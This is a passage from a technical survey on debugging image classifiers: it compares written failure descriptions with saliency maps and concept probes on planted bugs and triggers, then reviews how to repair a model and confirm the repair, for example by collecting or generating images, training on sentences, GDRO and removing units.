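| Word description | A set of images or a list of attributes, depending on the method | "Fails on waterbirds photographed on land" | Whether the sentence is true, and what causes the failures |

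### Concept vectors made from words

Probes and word descriptions overlap, because a concept vector can come from a sentence. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) trains a linear map from CLIP's vectors to the activations of the classifier under study, much like the adapters that Jiang and colleagues use to test sentences. It puts a phrase through CLIP and the map to get the concept vector v, then calculates S as TCAV does. In the second-to-last layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so once the map is trained, the user can test a phrase without any images.

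They tested this on chest X-rays. They trained one classifier on data that excluded every patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that the classifier could detect devices instead of collapsed lungs. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from doctors' reports by S for the class "collapsed lung". Among the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the full data.

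The difference is clear, but seeing it requires both classifiers. Someone with only the ordinary one would find devices in a quarter of its top sentences and might suspect a serious bias. Nicolson and colleagues can't determine whether those sentences reflect real reliance on devices, errors in the map or noise in the gradient.

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) explains single predictions with a related calculation. In one example, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Earlier text methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which fit almost any bird photograph, while the new method produced "wetland habitat". Most training images of that heron show wetlands, so the background plausibly caused the mistake. Replacing the background behind the jay would test this.

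### Which bugs change a saliency map

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested about 15 saliency methods on four kinds of bug. For one bug, which closely resembles the Waterbirds case, they put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the background.

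The maps did highlight the background. The researchers scored them with structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and nearly 0 for random ones. Against a reference map that put all the importance on the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. All of them scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison, but its reference map was partly based on each method's own map of the empty background, so it partly rewards a method for being consistent.

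The other bugs were harder to see:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. Maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same whether the network had trained on the wrong label or the right one, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.
- **Damaged weights.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps after the higher layers had lost everything they had learned.
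- **Unfamiliar images.** They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. The maps often looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing, although the ranking of the pixels was usually unrelated.

A map that looks sensible may therefore only reflect the outline of the object in the image.

In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of saliency map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings were 3 or 4 for a normal classifier, and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels. But participants who rejected a classifier mostly said they did so because of the predicted breeds, which they could see were wrong, rather than the maps.

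For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings were 2 or 3, and some people still recommended it. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, but this convinced them less than a wrong label did. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may depend less on predicted labels in a task they know nothing about. If a classifier predicts the right labels for the wrong reasons, people wouldn't be able to detect the problem from the labels.

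### Spurious correlations the user doesn't suspect

In the bird and dog experiment, every test image contained the suspicious background. A real user may not know what to look for, or may not have images that show it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if adding any of the signals moved fewer than 10%.

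When the images showed the hospital tag, saliency maps from the faulty networks had similarities of 0.47 to 0.88 with a map that put all the importance on the tag. For the blurred background, the similarities were only 0.13 to 0.35. A blur has no outline to highlight, so the sentence "relies on a blurred background" might describe this fault better than any map.

The maps also raised false alarms by marking the tag as important in normal networks that ignored it. Their similarity to the map that would be correct for a faulty network ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Saliency maps tend to highlight bright, sharp-edged objects like the tag even when the network doesn't use them. Someone who looked only at the tagged X-rays could easily have rejected a good network.

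On images without the tag, the maps from faulty and normal networks had similarities of about 0.3 to 0.4 for three of the four methods. This is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. But an engineer with only one network has no second map for comparison, and couldn't tell from an unusual map of an untagged X-ray that a hospital tag was involved.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. It also gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for faulty and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. Finding concepts automatically by cutting the images into segments didn't help much either, because the tag came out as a separate segment in only a quarter of the images.

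The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5. "Training examples" means that people saw the training images that most influenced a prediction.

| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, normal model | Informed, faulty model |
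|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed people with TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the signal is unknown. This seems slightly too harsh, since uninformed people rated the faulty model a point lower with a saliency map or TCAV than with no explanation, a statistically significant difference. But their median rating of 3 means they were undecided, and an undecided tester might well approve the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations when the signal is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective.

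These results suggest that natural-language descriptions could help by proposing concepts to test. TCAV worked once someone had named the right concept, so the hard part was thinking of it. A method that proposes "hospital tag" without a hint would solve that part, but the study didn't include one.

### Telling faulty networks from normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, removed people from the test and asked whether the pictures contain any sign of a fault. They trained 12 normal networks that differed only in their random starting points and assembled 24 faulty ones. For each network and image, they calculated

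anomaly score = (average distance from this network's picture to the normal networks' pictures) / (average distance between the normal networks' pictures)

The distance comes from a measure that agrees well with human judgements of similarity. A method detects a faulty network if the network's average score over 50 images is higher than every normal network's. This test would flag a normal network by chance about once in 13 tries.

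Each method missed at most one of the ten networks whose faults also reduced their ordinary accuracy. The table shows how many of the other 14 each one detected. Caricatures are synthetic images that show what a layer responds to in a photograph.

| Fault | Networks | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class number printed on some training images | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
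| Hidden trigger that changes the output | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients detected the printed class number, the fault most like the bird classifier's, every time. But it detected only one of the six networks with hidden triggers, and caricatures did best on those. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of fault a network has can't tell which method to rely on.

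Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was higher on images where a network misbehaves, such as those containing a trigger. They report that only 31% of the results were acceptable, meaning an AUC above 0.7. This figure understates how well saliency maps did, because seven of the eleven rows in the results are caricatures from different layers. For the four saliency methods alone, 36 of 56 results were acceptable, including all 24 for hidden triggers but only 12 of 32 for other faults.

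The researchers deliberately made these tests easy by providing 12 normal copies of the network for comparison, which few engineers have. A failure is therefore strong evidence against a method, but a success shows only that a program can find the information.

### Twelve planted triggers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tools help people identify a bug. The researchers planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face; four were styles applied to the whole image, such as a wood-grain texture; and four were ordinary objects. For example, a fork in a photograph could make the network answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of images, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

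They first tested 16 saliency methods under favorable conditions, using images that showed a patch. For each map, they calculated the correlation between the highlighted area and the patch's true location. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and has no access to the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and measures how much the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were modestly better than it on average, and the remaining ten were not.

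This seems to conflict with Denain and Steinhardt's results, in which saliency maps revealed nearly all the images with hidden triggers, but the two tests measure different things. A map can differ noticeably from the maps of 12 normal networks even though the trigger doesn't stand out in it, and someone with a single network has no other maps to compare it with.

The researchers then tested nine methods that need no images of the trigger, because they synthesise images or search for natural ones that push the network towards the wrong answer. Of the 1,000 people surveyed, a separate group of 100 saw the output of each method, and the remaining 100 saw the output of all nine. Each person looked at ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

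No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. The combination of all nine did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method revealed the styles in general. Some correct answers may have been lucky. One method produced what looked like random noise, and people who had to choose may have picked whichever picture the noise resembled most.

None of these methods produced descriptions in words, so the survey doesn't show whether words would have done better or worse. It also had no group that answered without images, so it doesn't measure how well people could do by eliminating unlikely options. It does show that people often can't recognise a bug from an image synthesised to expose it. A short caption could help. In a side experiment, Casper and colleagues used BLIP to caption sets of images that fooled a network and ChatGPT to summarise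 the captions. The summaries were right for images of cats and of children, but mostly missed the common feature when it was a colour or a pattern. Newer models would probably do better.

A contest on the same network comes closer to a direct comparison. The researchers had planted four more triggers and kept them secret, and *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports what five teams guessed. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. TextCAVs, the only entry based purely on words, identified all four, as did RFLA-Gen2, which generates images. The other three entries also produced images and identified three, three and one.

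Words did as well as the best images on four ordinary objects, but the people who made the guesses had designed the methods. TextCAVs also relied on a normal ImageNet network for comparison, ranking concepts by how much more strongly the faulty network responded to them. In the other part of the contest, 100 people per entry again chose from eight options for each of the 12 original triggers, and RFLA-Gen2 rather than TextCAVs set the new record. Words may have been at a disadvantage there, because eight of the 12 questions offered pictures as options. Planted triggers also create unusually strong links between an input and an output, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find with any method.

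### Text and saliency maps in a clinical study

The best direct comparison of text with saliency maps studies how people use a model's advice rather than how they debug the model. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students each judge 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI model, such as "pneumonia". Participants saw the advice alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The advice was right 70% of the time in every condition, though participants believed they were using four different models.

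Over all the X-rays, the four conditions didn't differ significantly. When the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with saliency maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They were most at risk of accepting wrong advice when the explanation contained a lot of correct medical information, which made them 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than if they had seen no explanation.

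The same tendency helped when the advice was right and the explanation was poor, because people given text still followed the advice. Text made people agree more often, whether or not they should have. They agreed 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Participants didn't notice the problem. They preferred written explanations and ranked saliency maps last, below even having no explanation. They also thought the model with saliency maps was about 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the same classifier gave the advice in both cases.

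The combination worked best when good explanations came with correct advice and poor ones with wrong advice. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than without an explanation and 4.5 points higher than with saliency maps alone.

Each of these explanations supported a single prediction, and the text generator had learned to write like a radiologist when given the predicted label. An engineer would use a failure description such as "fails on waterbirds photographed on land", which identifies a weakness in the model and so is less likely to make anyone trust a wrong prediction. The study still gives a reason to worry that engineers will accept a fluent diagnosis too easily, and to show them images with it.

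### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared words, saliency maps and probes on the same bugs in a vision model. The closest studies each cover part of the question:

- For *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers assessed written reports on classifiers trained with and without a gender bias. The workers judged the reports' accuracy, but didn't try to find the bias with saliency maps or probes.
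- *LINE* shows saliency maps beside text labels for six ImageNet classes, three of which depend heavily on spurious features. The labels agree with the maps, but only by eye.
- In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether saliency maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. Such ratings measure plausibility, and the students had no bugs to find.

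Claims that words are better than saliency maps for debugging rest on indirect evidence. The planted-bug studies show that saliency maps often fail, but that doesn't mean a description in words would have succeeded on the same bugs.

### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test would give every method the same faulty networks. The faults should suit different tools, and could include a tag with a clear location, a blur with no clear location, and a combination of two attributes. Some of the networks should answer correctly on the test images, so that people can't find the fault just by reading the labels. Li and colleagues' models with planted reliances would be one source of networks.

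Every method should also have the same access. If a method that uses word descriptions can compare the network with a normal one, as TextCAVs did in the contest, the saliency maps should also come with maps from a normal network. If one group can test new photographs, every group should be able to.

People should have equal time with each method. Otherwise, a method could do better just because people looked at the images for longer. In the clinical study, people spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a saliency map and 42.8 with text. The time limit should also cover any preparation, such as collecting photographs for a probe.

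One group should get the images and predictions with no explanation, because an engineer deciding whether to use a tool at all needs to know how well people do without it. In Johnson and colleagues' study, people who saw only random errors still wrote correct descriptions about a third of the time. Another group should get explanations taken from a different network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with this kind of control, in which people who saw saliency maps unrelated to the classifier predicted its decisions less accurately than people who saw no maps.

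People should describe the fault in their own words before they see any options. A list that includes "fork" gives the idea to someone who would never have thought of it, and the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that most of the difficulty is thinking of the fault. People could then predict the network's output on new photographs, to test whether they understand the fault or have only named it.

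Some of the networks in the comparison should have no planted fault. Suppose people with word descriptions report a fault in 70% of the faulty networks and 40% of the normal ones, while people with saliency maps report one in 50% and 15%. People with word descriptions find more faults, but the gap between their two rates is smaller, at 30 points rather than 35. Which method is better depends on whether missing a fault is worse than investigating a false one.

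### How many people and how many bugs

If n people each answer one question and a share p of them are right, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 people, as in the survey on planted triggers, the standard error of a percentage is at most √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points, so it must exceed 1.96 × 7.1 ≈ 14 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If one method scored 49% and another 40% on the same trigger, the difference would be too small to establish which method scores higher.

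If the true difference were 14 points, the study would detect it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 20 points. The table gives the approximate number of people needed per group to detect smaller differences, assuming about half the answers are right.

| True difference | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 |
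| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |

Comparing more methods requires larger differences between them. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and with 100 people per group and a Bonferroni correction, a difference has to exceed about 23 points. Counting false alarms also adds uncertainty. If each person judges one faulty and one normal network, the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates has a standard error of about 7 points in each group, and the difference between two groups' gaps has to exceed about 20 points. Confirming the 5-point lead for saliency maps in the example above would take far more people.

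Adding participants to a study doesn't make up for testing too few bugs. Suppose the advantage of words over saliency maps varies between bugs with a standard deviation of 25 points, because words suit some bugs and maps suit others. With 12 bugs, the average advantage has a standard error of 25/√12 ≈ 7 points, however many people take part. With 50 bugs, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. A study could cover 50 bugs without giving anyone more work if each participant were randomly assigned a few of them.

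## Repairing the model and confirming the repair

Once an engineer has confirmed that a bird classifier fails on waterbirds photographed on land, a written description of that failure can guide the repair. The engineer can use it to search for matching photographs or to prompt an image generator. If the classifier takes CLIP vectors as input, the description can itself be training data. The engineer can also use descriptions of units inside the network to decide which unit to remove.

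The right choice depends on the cause of the failure, which the sentence may not state.

| Cause | Repair that addresses it | Repair likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a subclass | Add real or generated images of it | More images of the class in general |
| Spurious correlation | Break the link in every class, hide the misleading feature, or give more weight to the groups that break the link | More images of one failing slice only |
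| Wrong labels | Correct or remove the labels | More images labelled the same way |
| Condition missing from the training data | Collect, generate or describe it | Reweighting the existing images |
| Objects that are small, hidden or blurred | Better images or a stronger model | Rebalancing the backgrounds |

For spurious correlations, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) covers both masking the misleading feature and adding images that balance it against the label. Adding images only to the slice in the description may not be enough to balance the data. The Waterbirds training set has about 1,060 waterbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land, 3,500 landbirds on land and 180 landbirds on water. If the engineer added 500 waterbirds on land, the background would still be a good clue to the label, because about 86% of the birds on land would be landbirds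 and 85% of the birds on water would be waterbirds. Splitting each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds would take about 1,000 more waterbirds on land and 3,300 more landbirds on water.

### Collecting matching images

HiBug, which tags images and counts errors, uses its worst slices to decide which new images to label. It ranks the slices by error rate and selects from the top until the selected slices cover 90% of the validation failures. It then divides the labelling budget among them in proportion to their failures and picks the matching unlabelled images on which the network is least confident. People label these images, and the network retrains on them together with the original data.

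Chen and colleagues compared this with adding the same number of random images, and with adding a coreset, a selection chosen to cover the variety in the pool. The table gives error rates on test images. The last column is the share of HiBug's improvement that random images also achieved.

| Task | Images added | Before | Random | Coreset | HiBug | Share from random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
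| Lipstick, trained from scratch | 8,000 | 9.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.3% | 40% |
| Lipstick, pretrained network | 8,000 | 9.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 42% |
| Retail products | 500 | 22.2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 78% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1,000 | 12.7% | 10.8% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 66% |

In the retail experiment, images selected with HiBug's descriptions produced a 16.2-point improvement, but random images produced 12.6 points, so only 3.6 points can be credited to the descriptions. The 500 added images were less than 1% of what the network had already trained on, so they could hardly have halved the error rate unless the pool differed from the training set in some general way. Most of the repair probably came from correcting that mismatch, which any image from the pool would help to do. HiBug's selection still left over a third fewer errors than random selection.

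In tests of HiBug2, the later version with a wider range of attributes, the share of the gain that random images also gave varied widely. On the bear photographs, it was about 63%. The average precision of a model that estimates people's poses rose from 82.2% to 83.9% with HiBug2's images and to 82.9% with random ones. The corresponding score for an object detector rose from 65.1% to 68.3% with HiBug2's images, but only to 65.5% with random ones.

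It is a little surprising that the detector gained from well-chosen data. Chen and colleagues had found that four detectors shared 86% of their worst slices on average, compared with 31% for three bear classifiers. They took this as a sign that detection errors come mostly from the difficulty of the task, such as hidden objects, rather than from the training data. The detector's gain means that a weakness many models share may still be repairable.

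Extra training images can be selected without words. Jain and colleagues represent a class's failures as a direction in CLIP's embedding space and add the images that lie furthest in that direction. In their test with depleted subclasses, this raised accuracy on those subclasses more than adding random or low-confidence images did, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The caption tells the engineer what kind of images are being added, but it isn't used to select them.

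### Generating matching images

When no suitable pool exists, developers can use the description to prompt an image generator. For the ten ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues wrote prompts that combined the class name with attributes from the worst slices, such as "black" and "snow". Adding 10,000 such images cut the error rate from 12.7% to 8.0%. Images generated from the class name alone cut it to 8.8%, so generic images gave 83% of the gain. Generated images also helped less than photographs. The error rate was 10.7% with 1,000 generated images and 9.8% with 1,000 photographs that HiBug selected.

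In a more tightly controlled test, Jain and colleagues generated 100 images per class from the caption of the hard images, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", and retrained only the network's last layer. This improved accuracy on real images close to the caption more than retraining on generic images did. Images generated from captions of easy images, such as cats indoors, improved accuracy on matching real images no more than generic images did. Targeted images seem to help more than generic ones only where the network has a weakness to correct.

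In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found almost no benefit from HiBug's prompts on the lipstick task. With 1,000 generated images, a ResNet's accuracy rose from 90.68% to 90.93%, and with 10,000 it was only 90.76%. They think the images differ too much from the training data and often lack the requested attributes. Their method, SafeFix, instead edits real training photographs, keeping the outlines and the label and changing only attributes such as hair colour or expression. A vision-language model then checks the edited attributes and the label, and rejects 20% to 30% of the images.

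With 1,000 images, this raised accuracy to 91.69%. Filtering HiBug's images gave 91.15% and editing without the filter gave 91.35%, so both steps contributed. The number of rare-case bugs fell from 10 to 4, though this count depends on the thresholds for calling a slice a bug.

Generated edits can also fail to fix the problem. Alavi (*Peel, Don't Whack*, 2026) tested a method that compares a network's mistakes with its confident successes, proposes differences in context, and retrains on images with that context changed. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 74.1% before the repair. It rose to 93.5% when the method could choose from a library of exact edits, but only to 80.0% with generated ones. The generated edits almost never damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background type. On celebrity faces, the repair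 slightly lowered accuracy on the worst group.

The opposite mistake, letting wrong edits through, is more dangerous. In a version of Waterbirds with planted watermarks, Alavi retrained a network on images with exact background swaps and deliberately included some wrong edits, which showed the other kind of bird under the original label. When 5% of the edits were wrong, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Checking a small sample by hand before retraining takes little effort and can catch such errors.

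### Training on sentences

DrML can use sentences in place of images both to test classifiers and to train them. To repair a classifier without new images, Zhang and colleagues wrote many sentences for each slice it failed on, such as gulls in bamboo forests, gave them the correct label, and continued training the classifier on the sentences' CLIP vectors.

They compared it with two methods that change how the network learns from existing photographs. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network, then trains a second with more weight on the first one's mistakes. Group-robust training, or GDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed, divides the training images into groups by label and background and minimises the loss on the worst group:

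minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the network's weights and L_g is the average loss on group g. Training gives more influence to whichever group has the highest loss, so 56 waterbirds on land can affect the weights as much as thousands of landbirds on land. This works only if training stops before the network memorises the training data, because once the loss is near zero on every group, there is no high-loss group to prioritise.

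| Slice | Original accuracy | After training on sentences | JTT | GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Landbirds on land | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

GDRO is clearly best on waterbirds on land, where sentences do slightly worse than JTT. But GDRO requires a background label for every training image, and its accuracy fell by more than five points on landbirds on land, the largest group. If new photographs had the same mix of groups as the training set, overall accuracy would rise from about 96.7% to 97.4% with sentences and fall to about 93.8% with GDRO. GDRO is still the better choice for someone who expects the mix to change or can't accept failure on a rare group. Someone without background labels whose classifier uses CLIP vectors can get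 a good part of the improvement by writing sentences.

GDRO can't reweight a group that has no images. Zhang and colleagues argue that sentences can repair a model's failures on such a group, but their main repair results cover only birds and faces. The face training set had too few Black people, and sentences raised accuracy on that group only from 90.0% to 90.8%.

Retraining only the last layer on a smaller set with group labels is sometimes better than GDRO. In Alavi's comparison on Waterbirds, it brought worst-group accuracy to 92.2%, compared with 86.3% for GDRO. This approach depends on the earlier layers already representing the bird well. Alavi's own method worked almost as well on the last layer alone when the network was pretrained on ImageNet (95.7%, compared with 98.2% for the whole network). When the network was trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts,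 applying the method to the last layer alone reached 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for the whole network.

These gains were measured on data with strong correlations. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied the strength of a planted correlation in images of handwritten digits. Repairs brought no substantial gain when 85% or fewer of the images with the misleading feature had the associated label. At 95%, the proportion in Waterbirds, most methods gained about 5 to 10 points of AUC. The pattern was less regular on chest X-rays. An engineer whose data has a mild correlation should probably expect smaller gains than the Waterbirds results suggest.

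### Removing units

Descriptions of units make it possible to repair a model without retraining it. The MILAN paper, which describes units in free text, trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. The classifier's accuracy was 58.8% on test images with a random class name in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text.

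MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 units examined contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers ranked these units by how much accuracy on ordinary images fell when they removed each one, then removed units starting with those that had the smallest effect. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that removing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, a little under half of the drop the text had caused.

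As a control, the researchers ranked all the units in the same way, ignoring their descriptions, and removed them in order. That gained less than one point, so the descriptions did identify units that mattered for this fault. The 4.9-point gain is somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers used misleading images to decide when to stop. When they made that decision without those images, the gain was 3.1 points. An engineer who knew about the printed names could also retrain on images without them, but removing units is useful when retraining is too expensive or the original data are gone.

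### Confirming that the repair worked

A repaired model needs to be tested on new images from the failing slice, because the old ones helped to define the failure. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) split a set of misclassified images in two and used one half to find similar photographs online. After retraining with these photographs, the network got 36.3% of that half right, but only 29.6% of the other half. Adding random photographs of the same classes instead gave 20.2% on the other half. The network had originally misclassified every image in both halves, so some recovery would be likely after any retraining.

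SafeFix shows why the number of new test images matters too. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%. These percentages imply a slice of 103 images, of which the repaired model classified five more correctly than the original did. The slice also came from the validation images that had helped to identify pink objects as a problem, so part of the gain could be regression to the mean.

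Gao and colleagues ran the most complete check. Their tool, AdaVision, helps a person search the web for a model's failures. They took 30 failing topics in six ImageNet classes, such as lemons next to tea, and fine-tuned a large classifier on 20 images per topic. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on 600 other web images that matched only the class name. The table gives the accuracy of the original and both fine-tuned versions.

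| Test images | Before | Generic images | Images from failing topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the topics, from the same web collection | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| New images of the topics, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Related topics with other labels | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| All of ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The control accounts for 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained in the first row. The second row shows that the classifier hadn't merely adapted to one image collection. The third row tests whether the repair replaced the old errors with new ones. The classifier had often mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, and a careless repair could have made it mistake consommé for lemons. Accuracy on consommé and 18 other such topics didn't fall overall.

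ImageNet accuracy alone would have been a poor test of the repair. It barely changed in any version of the model because the failing topics make up a tiny part of the dataset. It can't confirm that the repair worked, but it can rule out severe general damage, which does happen. When Singla and colleagues added their whole pool of loosely labelled web images instead of a selection, accuracy on the 160 classes they wanted to improve fell from 62.9% to 49.2%.

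### Repairs that damage other slices

A repair can improve the slice it targets and still do harm elsewhere, as retraining on teddy bears did in the HiBug2 experiment. SafeFix's added images could even harm the slice they depicted. For a CLIP-based lipstick classifier, red hair was rare but not a diagnosed weakness, and adding red-haired faces lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.81 points. Adding faces with yellow hair, which was a diagnosed weakness, raised accuracy on that slice by 5.14 points.

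Alavi explains one way this happens when a network relies on several shortcuts. In a simplified linear model, each clue contributes a fixed amount of evidence, and the answer is right if the total is positive:

total = evidence from the bird + clues that agree with the label − clues that disagree

Suppose the bird contributes 2 to the score, the background 3 and a watermark 2.5. A waterbird on water with a landbird's watermark scores 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the network classifies it correctly. After a repair that makes the network ignore backgrounds, the score is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the network gets it wrong because the background no longer offsets the watermark. When both clues are misleading, the score rises from −3.5 to −0.5, so the repair improves the worst case even though the network now misclassifies a group it used to get right.

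Alavi found a milder form of the same pattern in the bird photographs with watermarks. Training the network to ignore backgrounds lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training it to ignore watermarks lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Each repair alone raised accuracy on the worst group, which started at 66.5%, and repairing both shortcuts together raised it to 98.2%.

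Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every combination of shortcuts: four groups for two shortcuts, sixteen for four. An engineer who knows of only one shortcut can't list all these combinations, so it makes sense to search for failures again on the repaired model, as Chen and colleagues did with the lipstick network. HiBug no longer listed pensive faces or the link between "female" and "lipstick" as bugs, but it still listed sad faces.
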